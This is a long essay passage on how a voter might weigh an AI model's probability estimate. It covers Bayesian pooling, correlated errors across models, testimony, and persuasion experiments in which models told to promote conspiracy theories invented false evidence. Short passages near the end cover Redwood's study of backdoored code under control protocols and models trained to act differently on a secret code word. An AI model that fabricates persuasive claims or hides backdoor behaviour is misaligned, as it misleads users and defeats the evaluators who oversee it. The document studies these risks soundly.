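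The bottom row shows what Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. If two people watch a horse race and each is 80% confident that the same horse won, both should become more confident when they compare notes, rising to about 94% if their opinions are independent and they started from even odds. Easwaran and colleagues borrow another example from David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident about the right dose of a drug and an equally qualified colleague, asked for an independent opinion, is 96% confident of the same dose. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident even though her colleague agrees with her, whereas Upco would raise her confidence above 99%.

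Averaging also makes the result depend on the order in which someone consults advisers. Someone at 30% who meets an adviser at 50% and then one at 80%, averaging each time, ends up at 60%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends up at 52.5%, whereas Upco gives 63% in either order.

However, Upco goes wrong if the two opinions rest on the same evidence. Suppose two forecasters each say there is a 20% chance of rain, only because it rains on one day in five at that time of year. Multiplying their odds gives a chance of about 6%, although neither has any evidence about that particular day. Dividing by the odds they both started from brings the answer back to 20%. Easwaran and colleagues present Upco as a useful shortcut and accept that only a full Bayesian calculation is right in every case.

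The voter should adopt the model's figure if it is well calibrated and already reflects everything she knows. If she has relevant evidence that the model lacked, she should combine the two. Suppose the employer's threat to close is twice as likely in a region where the wage rise would cost jobs as in one where it wouldn't. Combining this with the model's 70% probability of job losses gives 82%. If she tells the model about the threat and it revises its figure, she should use the new figure and not count the threat again. If she asks the same question twice and gets 70% and then 60%, averaging is about right, because both figures come from one source. Multiplying their odds would give 78%, which is higher than either.

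A reader may also need to correct the probability a model states. If, in some field, only 60% of the claims it rates 70% likely turn out to be true, she should treat its "70%" as 60%.

Upco can also help when two authorities disagree, one of the cases where Lange would have the voter withhold deference. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own, and that laypeople can sometimes use it to resolve disagreements among experts. If the model's estimate were 70% and an economist's, based on separate evidence, were 20%, a voter who began at 50% would end up at 37%. But an economist and a model trained on economists' writings probably share much of their evidence, so she should not treat the 37% as exact.

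### Ten models, fewer than two opinions

If one model's "yes" raises the voter's confidence in job losses from 50% to 80%, she may be tempted to ask nine more models. If all ten said yes, and each were right 80% of the time with independent errors, the odds of job losses would be about a million to one.

In practice, models often make the same errors. Statisticians adjust for this with an "effective" number of opinions:

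*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. If the correlation is 0.6, ten models count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent models. A hundred would count as about 1.7, and adding more would barely raise the total.

Several recent studies have measured how often models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. The 60% is a rate of agreement, not a correlation,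 so it can't be used as *ρ* in the formula.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more overlap in a specialised field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, but a user without the answers could not have told which one.

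Other studies estimate the correlation between models' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent ones. Kohli calculated that a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the errors had been independent, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. It was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model.

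*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three more recent systems, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on picking the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The paper also tested five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on a larger set of pairs from the same benchmark, using two styles of prompt for each model. The errors in these ten sets of verdicts had a correlation of only about 0.2, so the ten were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, though these models were much less accurate.

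*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates of unfamiliar quantities, a task closer to the voter's. On one set of questions, the errors in single answers had a correlation of 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. At those correlations, asking ten different models would be like having 1.6 independent opinions, and asking one model ten times would be like having 1.1. Averaging fifteen models did not reduce their bias, although independent errors would have reduced it by a factor of nearly four.

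Not every published correlation can be used in the formula. Spiro reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' errors on the Metaculus questions and concludes that the models amount to a single oracle with some noise. But the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so the same outcome is part of every model's error. Suppose two people independently picked a random number between 0% and 100% for each question, and half of the events happened. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. The models did better than random guessing, so the comparison is not exact, but 0.77 is not good evidence that three models are worth little more than one.

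*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) has a related weakness. It estimates that five models were equivalent to 1.6 independent ones by measuring how far their answers varied together. Five perfect models would always agree, so this method would count them as one. The voter needs to know how often models are wrong together, because she hopes they will agree on right answers.

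Agreement among models can still be strong evidence where questions have definite answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on only 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. The shared errors that were confirmed on inspection came from a common assumption or convention. In one, all four calculated an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared, confident errors on similar questions, but in too few cases to be sure. On one question, every model chose the same option and the answer key gave another, so the key may have been wrong.

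The effective number is a rough guide to how much weight a group of models deserves, but Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Kohli's results show accuracy more directly. The nine models were individually right about 68% of the time, and 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when unanimous. A unanimous answer from the nine models is therefore considerably stronger evidence than one model's answer, but far weaker than a unanimous answer from nine independent judges.

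All these studies used questions with an answer key, or at least a majority of human judgements to serve as one. Nobody can measure shared errors this way on questions with no agreed answer. On such questions, agreement among models may reflect only the most common opinion in their training text. Disagreement may be more useful to the voter. Models trained on similar text by similar methods would tend to give the same answer, so if they differ, the evidence is probably mixed or the answer depends on small changes of wording.

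She could look for sources whose errors are less alike, but this has a drawback if the extra sources are weak. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones and raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote improved from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored on their own. An economist with access to unpublished payroll records would probably add more to the first model's answer than a tenth model would.

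### When everyone has asked the same model

People's opinions overlap too, and shared use of a model could make them overlap more. Suppose five friends each tell the voter that there is a 70% chance of job losses. If each had worked this out from separate evidence, starting from even odds, she should be almost 99% confident. If all five had asked the same model and repeated its figure, she should be only 70% confident. If three had repeated the model's figure and two had reached theirs independently, she should be about 93% confident, because the model's estimate should count only once.

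She cannot easily tell these cases apart. Friends who asked the same model may give her differently worded explanations, and some may have forgotten where their opinion came from. *The problem of graceful deference*, an essay about deference among people, describes how this creates a false consensus. Its author worked on decision theory to help reduce the risks of advanced AI. When people asked why, he gave a long theoretical justification, but he now wishes he had said it was mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on those risks, was working on it. He thinks unspoken deference like this helped lead a whole community to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build dangerous systems.

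Deferring to an AI system can make each person more accurate but the group's majority vote less accurate. Suppose 101 people are each right 65% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. If they all deferred to a system that was right 85% of the time, each person would become more accurate, but the vote would be right only 85% of the time.

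Real people's errors are not independent either. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, a group of 101 people is equivalent to about five independent people, and a majority of five would be right about 76% of the time. On that rough estimate, the group would do better by following the system. But then nobody would have an independent opinion to compare with the system's, so the group would lose a way of noticing the system's mistakes.

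Spiro also looked for signs that this was already happening on Metaculus. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and tested whether the community's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers. They had, but the effect was not significant after allowing for the movement of both towards the true outcome. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its second reading also came from the first forecasts after the start of February 2023, when few people had been using chatbots for long, so it is weak evidence about forecasters today.

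The essay recommends that people keep deferring where they need to, but say when they do. With a model, this works best if they write down their own estimate before they ask. A friend who says "I thought 50%, then the model's estimate was 70%" gives the voter both figures, so she can count the model's only once.

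## The case for giving weight only to reasons one can assess

Preemption and the total evidence view both allow the model's 70% to change the voter's mind. The stricter view allows only the explanation that came with it to do so. A point about shop wages in her town may change her mind if she can follow and check it, but a paragraph that depends on a statistical method she has never studied should not.

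People defend giving weight only to reasons one can assess in three ways. Some say that a model's statements are not testimony, so a user can't believe something on the model's word. Others say that accepting a model's verdicts leaves people with less understanding and poorer judgement. A third argument is that a question stays contested only because no source has proved reliable on it.

### Can a model testify?

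Most philosophers who write about testimony restrict it to persons. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the restriction. The first is that a testifier must intend to tell the hearer something. The second is that other people must be able to hold the testifier responsible for her testimony. Sanford Goldberg points out that when a computer gives a false result, people blame the programmer or the user. The third is that the hearer must be able to trust the testifier in a sense that, for Annette Baier, includes the possibility of betrayal, whereas a machine that fails can only disappoint.

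If these assumptions are right, nobody has told the voter anything about wages. She has read sentences that look like an economist's assertions, but the reasons that justify taking an economist's word don't apply to them.

Freiman does not conclude that people should ignore models. He reports that talking with ChatGPT about the impact of immigration changed his views on affirmative action, and he thinks philosophers need a concept for such cases. He proposes "AI-testimony", which has three conditions: the output states something that can be true or false, no other human is directly involved in producing and delivering it, and it seems to the hearer like human speech. He had argued in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024) that beliefs formed this way fit neither of the usual categories, since people who rely on an instrument read signs rather than sentences. *Taking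 It Not at Face Value* (2024) also finds both categories inadequate and proposes a classification that depends less on the AI's properties. Bell doubts that new concepts help much with practical questions. He would treat a model as if it were a human testifier wherever the comparison is useful, without claiming that it is one.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) make a harsher charge in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter, unlike a liar, does not care whether what he says is true. They argue that language models produce at least what they call soft bullshit, speech produced without concern for its truth, because developers design the models to produce text that looks like a statement of fact. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, and they think models may produce this too,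 if their design gives them something like intentions. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a short online reply, objects that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents.

The reply to the worry about belief applies here too. A thermometer's readings are evidence because they vary with the temperature, even though a thermometer does not testify. Even Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", accepts that a passenger who finds out that a machine is speaking keeps her grounds for believing the train times. Frankfurt also allowed that bullshit may be true. If a man doesn't care about the truth, his statements probably won't follow it closely, but we would have to measure whether the same holds for a model. Its training text includes a great deal written by people who did care about the truth, and developers can reward correct answers wherever someone can check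 them.

Manufacturers test thermometers against known temperatures, but nobody can test the model that way on the voter's question, and the graders who shaped its answers had no known answer to reward. The charge that the model is indifferent to truth is therefore strongest on contested questions. It gives reason to expect a likelihood ratio closer to 1, though it does not show that the ratio is exactly 1.

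Responsibility also bears on how reliable the model is likely to be. An economist who gets the forecast badly wrong may lose clients or standing, which gives her a reason to be careful. The model has nothing to lose, although its developer does. The voter can take this difference into account without first deciding whether the model testified.

### Understanding and practical judgement

Suppose the voter adopts the 70% figure, and the regional government then amends the law to phase in the increase over four years. If she understood why the original plan threatened jobs, she might be able to work out whether the amendment helps. With only a verdict, she has to ask again. She also can't explain her position to a neighbour, except by saying where she got it.

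The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry about practical judgement, which Aristotle called *phronesis*. It is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and decide well, and people acquire it by making decisions. Judges who follow sentencing guidelines and managers who rely on an algorithm to choose staff exercise less judgement of their own. Eisikovits and Feldman think that losing enough of this practice could weaken a person's judgement generally, even if each automated decision were fairer than the human one it replaced. On an Aristotelian view, the loss matters in itself, because using one's reason is part of living well.

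A critic can reply that people harmed by bad human judgements would rather have better decisions than a judge with more practice. Nick Bostrom, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has similarly argued that people should defer whenever feasible to a future superintelligence whose beliefs are more likely than theirs to be true.

A compromise called epistemic heed holds that people should reason for themselves as much as possible and also heed the system's opinion whenever possible. Its proponents had in mind a perfect superintelligence that could guard people against their mistakes. Current chatbots are not guaranteed to do this, so heeding one can only mean taking its answer seriously as evidence. The voter would then follow the total evidence view, but with a duty to think first.

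The worry about lost judgement seems to give her a good reason to work through the question herself, but no reason to keep her estimate at 50% after she hears the answer. She could move to 60% and still spend the evening reading about labour demand. The worry is stronger when a person mainly wants to understand an issue, as many philosophers think is the case with moral questions.

### If no source has proved itself

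If a forecaster or institute had proved reliable on the effects of minimum wages, people could consult it and the dispute would be largely over. No source has done so, and proponents of this view therefore argue that an assertion from any of them is worthless and that only an argument should change anyone's mind.

Even if no one has shown that the source is reliable, it does not follow that the source is no better than chance. Suppose the voter thinks the model is equally likely to be right about 70% of questions like hers or only 50%. She should then expect it to be right 60% of the time, so its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises her confidence in "yes" from 50% to 60%. The answer would be worthless only if she thought the model was just as likely to be worse than chance by a given margin as to be better by that margin. This could happen if, for instance, the training text leaned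 heavily towards a mistaken view, but she would need some reason to think it as likely as the alternative.

The premise also counts against relying on arguments. Economists on both sides have read each other's papers for decades and still disagree, so the published arguments have not settled the question among the people best able to judge them. They are probably no safer a guide for someone who can follow only a few. An argument does have one advantage over a verdict, because it may contain a fact the voter did not know, such as the share of local workers whose pay would rise. But to benefit, she has to tell relevant facts from misleading ones, and several large experiments cast doubt on how well readers do this.

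### Arguments for true and false conclusions

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false. If people can recognise better arguments, the models arguing against the theories should usually have changed people's beliefs more than the models arguing for them.

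In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the case for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and the case against lowered it by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version produced much the same result. In both studies, people rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than the arguments against it. They had picked theories they found partly credible, which may have made them more receptive to the arguments in favor.

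The table gives the average change in belief for most of the models. The last column shows how many of the checked claims were false when the model argued for the theory.

| Model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
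| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of the false case by about two-thirds and left the true case about as persuasive as before. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was supposed to support the theory but didn't, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, the false case was only 64% as effective as without the instruction. GPT-5.2, which the researchers also allowed to invent evidence, mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote. People assigned to hear its case in favour ended up 14 points less convinced.

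These results are awkward for anyone who wants to set sources aside and judge arguments alone. Suppose two equally unsure people were both assigned to hear the case for a false theory, one from Claude Opus 4.6 and the other from GPT-5.2. On average, the first would have become much more confident in the theory and the second less confident. A property of the source protected people, and they could not have detected it by judging how good each paragraph sounded.

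The studies found some sign of an advantage for truth. In the first, the case against the theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while the case for it moved only 7% that far. The later study also asked people to write a social media post. Arguments against a theory made them much less willing to share posts supporting it, while arguments for it had little effect on what they would share. Perhaps people are more careful when others can see what they believe.

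After hearing the false case in the first study, people had a second conversation in which a model corrected the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The reversal may owe as much to information about the source as to the arguments, because the researchers told people that the first model had misled them. For that reason, and because the correction came last, the result does not establish that readers judge well once they have heard both sides.

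### The number of claims and their accuracy

People arguing about a minimum wage rise usually cannot point to a conclusion known to be false, as Costello and colleagues could, but researchers can still check the claims a model makes in its argument. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, then used an automated system to check 466,769 of the models' claims. The system's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

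Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The models were more persuasive when the researchers told them to provide facts and evidence than when they were told to tell stories or appeal to the person's values. Each extra claim went with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 percentage points. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In another test, the researchers generated at least 12 replies at each turn and chose the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This made some open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

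The most persuasive combinations made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average was under 6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. At those rates, a person in one of the most persuasive conversations would get roughly 15 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate in an average conversation.

Being false does not seem to make a claim more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, across all conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasive effect after accounting for the total number of claims. It seems that models make more mistakes when they try to include more claims, and that readers find the mistakes about as convincing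 as the facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people in its later experiments. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They also beat professional canvassers at changing attitudes and at raising money for charity.

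A typical debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation, and its advantage disappeared. Debaters who had practised against the model did just as well. The people they were trying to persuade could hardly tell which claims were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how far people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned just as much when the claims were inaccurate.

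When the researchers contacted 2,782 of these people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Waiting before acting on a conversation therefore removes much of the benefit of good arguments along with much of the harm from bad ones.

Someone who favours assessable reasons can fairly object that all these people let claims they had not checked change their minds, which the stricter view forbids. The experiments leave open what would happen if readers gave weight only to claims they had actually assessed. But they do show that a reader cannot rely on her own impression that she has assessed a claim, since the conversations left people feeling well informed whether or not the information was accurate. To follow the view safely, the voter needs to check specific claims against something outside the conversation.

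### Epistemic learned helplessness

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander draws a nearly opposite lesson in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A friend in business had complained that he could not find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, that is, accepting a conclusion once they had seen a valid argument for it. Alexander thought most people were right to lack this skill. As a young man he had found books of fringe history completely convincing. Then he read the rebuttals, which convinced him just as completely, and then the replies to the rebuttals.

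Alexander concluded that if false arguments in some field sound as good to him as true ones, he can't use how good an argument sounds to judge whether it is true. In the terms used earlier, the likelihood ratio is 1, so he should keep his previous opinion. He called this "epistemic learned helplessness," after the psychological term for when animals or people stop trying to escape something unpleasant because their earlier attempts made no difference. Alexander thinks giving up can be sensible in this case.

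The results of Costello and colleagues fit this advice quite well. The average person in their first two studies would have done better to ignore any persuasive case for a conspiracy theory, and could not tell that such a case was false from how convincing it sounded. Applied strictly, though, the rule would also have made people ignore the true case. Refusing to follow any unfamiliar argument prevents many new errors but leaves all the existing ones uncorrected.

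The rule also leaves open where Alexander's reader should get her starting opinion. On most subjects, it comes from teachers, newspapers, doctors and the apparent consensus of experts. She therefore has to judge sources, just as the voter does when she asks how reliable the model is. People may not be good at this either. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and rose more among people who had just heard the case for the conspiracy theory. Across all four studies, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction.

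It is hard to tell from a conversation whether a source is trustworthy. A voter has a better chance if she looks at evidence the model did not supply, such as independent tests of its accuracy. Such evidence helps her less in judging a specific argument the model makes, since published tests rarely cover it.

### Readers who can check part of an argument

Most readers can check some parts of an argument but not others. Suppose the model argues that raising the minimum wage will probably cost jobs, because the new minimum would be 75% of the typical wage in the region and studies generally find job losses when a minimum is that high. The voter can look up the wage figures, and she can see that the conclusion follows if the studies found what the model claims. But she cannot judge whether the studies are any good.

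On the strictest version of the view, she should give this argument no weight because she cannot assess one of its steps. That standard would rule out nearly every argument about economic policy. If she provisionally accepts the step about the studies, she is partly relying on the model's word. She can rely on it less by asking what Goldman called a secondary question, in this case whether economists have published such findings. She could probably find out from a recent review of the research.

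Checking a few claims also gives her evidence about the ones she leaves unchecked. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, 6% of standard GPT-4o's claims for a theory were false when it had been told to be accurate, and 23% were false when it had not. Suppose she thinks the explanation in front of her is equally likely to have either error rate, and she checks five claims chosen at random. All five would be true 73% of the time at the lower rate and 27% at the higher. Finding no errors would therefore raise the chance that the explanation has the lower error rate from 50% to 73%, and finding at least one would reduce it to 27%. Picking at random matters because the claims that are easiest to check may also be the ones a model is most likely to get right.

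Checking works for facts but helps much less against selective argument. With standard GPT-4o, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theory by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. The model could choose which truths to mention, like the chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulated, and checking those claims would not show what it left out. The voter would have to look for the missing facts separately, for example by starting a new conversation, asking for the strongest evidence against job losses, and checking some of that as well.

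The part of the view that holds up is a rule about how to use an explanation. The voter can give full weight to a claim she has confirmed, whoever made it. For the steps she can't confirm, she has to go by how reliable the model is, and the explanation's fluency should make no difference. If she confirms the wage figures but can't find out anything about the studies, most of her confidence in job losses will still depend on how much she trusts the model.

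## The case for trusting a system whose reasoning has been tested on other questions

The voter can't check most of the reasons behind the model's 70%, and nobody will ever observe her region without the wage rise. Some researchers reply that people can instead test the system's methods on questions whose answers they can check. If those methods have repeatedly led to the right answer, the system's view deserves some weight on questions that people can't check.

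Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence about a human expert. But the voter would have to infer from a model's success on other kinds of question that it is reliable on hers, which is the problem of transfer. Supporters of this approach try to make that inference safer by testing how a system reasons as well as how often it is right.

### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of a future with advanced AI, described the idea at length in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He was thinking of systems much more capable than those of 2024.

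His plan starts with forecasting. A developer can take a model that has only seen text written up to 2021, ask it what happened in 2022, and reward accurate forecasts. But there is only one history. Once the developer has trained a model on whether there was a recession in 2008, the model has also picked up information about unemployment and health in the years that followed, so questions about those no longer test it properly. The lives of a million workers are much more independent of one another and could supply plenty of training questions. The few large questions, such as those about recessions, are more useful for testing whether the skill extends to them.

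The next step is to write down rules for reasoning. Shulman would do this with constitutional AI, a method Anthropic had already developed, in which a developer states rules in plain language and a model judges which of two answers follows them better. One rule might require the system to ask whether it would reach the same conclusion if the political sides were swapped. Another might require it to state its hypothesis before looking at the data, or to run every reasonable version of an analysis and report the whole spread of results.

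Shulman thinks simple rules can make a large difference because they have done so in science. He says only about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result, and he says the studies accepted this way hold up about as often as they should.

Researchers would then measure how each rule affects a system's accuracy on questions with knowable answers, and keep the set that works best. Shulman wants this set to be as small and simple as possible, because a huge rulebook could contain the answer its writers wanted for every case.

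Shulman would also test the rules by training an AI to obey them while trying to get a falsehood past them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had recently tried something similar with computer code. Its researchers had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors and tested ways of getting correct programs out of it without letting a backdoor through. They made some progress but did not fully succeed. Shulman's ideal is a set of rules under which a system can succeed by telling the truth but never by trying to deceive.

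People would ask such a system about the hardest topics only after all this. Even then, Shulman would look for a difficult test with a known answer, such as whether a system given only the data available in 1900 could anticipate quantum mechanics.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan as a contest. Developers would build several very capable systems that form beliefs in different ways. One might put more weight on intuitions about particular cases, another on simple theories, and a third on fitting the data closely. People would see which does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the winner, or a mixture of the best few, the questions whose answers nobody can check.

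Shulman's example of what this would achieve is close to the voter's case. On many disputed questions, he says, the most reasonable view may be that a claim is 70% likely, but people who find the claim convenient treat it as certain and their opponents treat it as false. A system that both sides knew to be unbiased could give them that 70% estimate.

### Separating good methods from lucky ones

When many methods are compared, the one that scores best may just have been lucky. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 sets of rules on the same 100 questions, and each set has a true accuracy of 60%. If their errors are unrelated, the best set will probably score about 75% by chance. With 1,500 questions, the best score would probably be only about 64%. The developer can guard against this by using many questions and then testing the winner again on new ones.

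Until recently, people had to write forecasting questions and look up the outcomes, which limited the number of questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents do both. It generated 1,499 varied questions about real events and found the answers several months later.

Most of these questions have answers within months, but many contested questions concern much longer periods. Lukas Finnveden, who credits Shulman with many of his ideas, discusses how to apply lessons from the former to the latter in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He expects systems to learn to forecast tomorrow's news mostly by practice, because new results arrive every day, and their skill may consist of habits that nobody can put into words. For events one to twelve months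 ahead, he thinks there will be too little data to learn this way, but enough to show which types of reasoning do better. Beyond a year, there are hardly any results to learn from, so he would apply the lessons from medium-term questions to long-term ones.

He wants these lessons to be understandable to people. Someone can judge whether a lesson such as "arguments from analogy tend to do badly" applies to a new subject. If the laboratory finds only that a particular 100,000-word prompt gives good results, nobody can tell whether it will still work on a new subject.

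Researchers could also train a model only on text from before a certain date, perhaps 30 years ago, and ask it about the decades since. This is difficult because web articles often change after publication, so a page dated 2015 may include information from 2020.

Finnveden's *Project ideas* (Forethought, 2024) mentions Tom Davidson's proposal to train AI systems to point out arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. Readers in the experiments on conspiracy theories were bad at noticing such arguments. If a system learned to recognise them on questions with known answers, the skill might carry over to questions where no one knows the answer. The voter could then ask the system to mark such arguments in the model's case about wages.

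### Who should do the testing

A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result. Shulman gives the example of an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets a recommendation that suits OpenAI very well. Finnveden would have independent evaluators publish reports on how truthful popular models are. They could measure:

- how many of a model's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false
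- whether the model contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences
- whether it becomes more evasive, or relies on different sources, when a question is the same in every respect except that the answer matters to the developer or to a political side
- whether people get better or worse at answering factual questions on a topic after discussing it with the model

The last of these could be especially useful to the voter. A model can mislead without saying anything false, and nobody can directly check its conclusion about job losses. But an evaluator could quiz people before and after they read the model's answer, asking what share of local workers earn the minimum wage or what happened to employment after earlier increases. If their answers were less accurate afterwards, that would be a reason to doubt the model's conclusion too. Shulman suggests the same test for newspaper articles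 that create a false impression from true facts.

*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* proposes "epistemic virtue evals", which would test reasoning habits directly. They would look for qualities that people want in a trusted adviser, such as honesty and calibration.

Evaluators can also be biased, so both Shulman and Finnveden want people with different politics to take part, either by auditing the same system or by training their own. Shulman notes that a conservative legislator might more easily trust Grok, made by one of Elon Musk's companies, than a model made by people she sees as opponents. If left-wing and right-wing developers each rewarded their systems only for accurate predictions and the systems then agreed, an outsider would have good reason to believe the result without understanding how the systems worked. Shulman compares this to the way scientists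 of different religions agree about the age of the dinosaurs, even though their religions give conflicting accounts of creation.

This agreement is stronger evidence the more independent the systems are. Shulman would let each side either train its own model or start from an existing one. If both sides start from the same model, their systems inherit the same mistakes, and their agreement is much weaker evidence. The earlier studies found that even separately trained models share many errors. The best evidence would come from systems whose answers were unwelcome to their makers. If a model built by opponents of the wage rise found no job losses, or one built by its supporters found some, the voter could reasonably give that answer extra weight.

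Finnveden adds that rivals might be willing to agree on a method today, because nobody knows which side a well-tested system would favour on most disputes. Once they know its answers, the losing side has a motive to reject the method.

Independent testing has a technical limit too. A developer can train a model to behave normally except when it receives a secret code word. Shulman says that governments cannot reliably find such backdoors even in ordinary software, and that the problem is also unsolved for AI. An ordinary voter cannot inspect a model herself, so she would have to trust the evaluators. Judging them may be easier, since she can find out who funds them and whether their rivals get the same results.

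### Does good reasoning carry over?

The main objection is that the methods that work on checkable questions may be wrong for the rest. Bentham's Bulldog, who favours Shulman's plan, admits this. Success in the sciences may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data. On some other questions, most obviously moral ones, the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and a system could reason perfectly from bad ones.

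The way developers train models gives another reason for doubt. A comment on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* argues that current systems need far more data than people do to learn the same things, and compensate by training on enormous amounts. This makes them superhuman where feedback is plentiful, as in games, mathematics and coding, while they lag in areas such as philosophy and long-term strategy. If so, a high score may mainly show that the developer had plenty of feedback to train on, which contested questions lack.

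Scott Alexander, who wrote about epistemic learned helplessness, ran into the problem himself in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He describes AI systems that now forecast about as well as the best people, and suggests that forecasting could become "the opinion layer of AI". A developer would find the method that best predicts known outcomes and use it for questions of opinion, instead of choosing the opinions itself. But when he asked two of these systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which his own movement was backing, they put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He adopted neither figure, deciding that the question was outside the range in which the systems had proved reliable, and admitted that this looked bad in an essay about other people's stubbornness.

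His reason, that specialists in AI have sometimes predicted its progress better than expert forecasters did, might well be a good one. But he gave it after seeing the answer, and anyone can find some way in which a contested question differs from the ones in a test. Deciding beforehand which questions a system's record covers would be more convincing. The voter could ask herself, before she sees the model's answer, whether success at forecasting employment would persuade her that the model understood the effects of wage policy.

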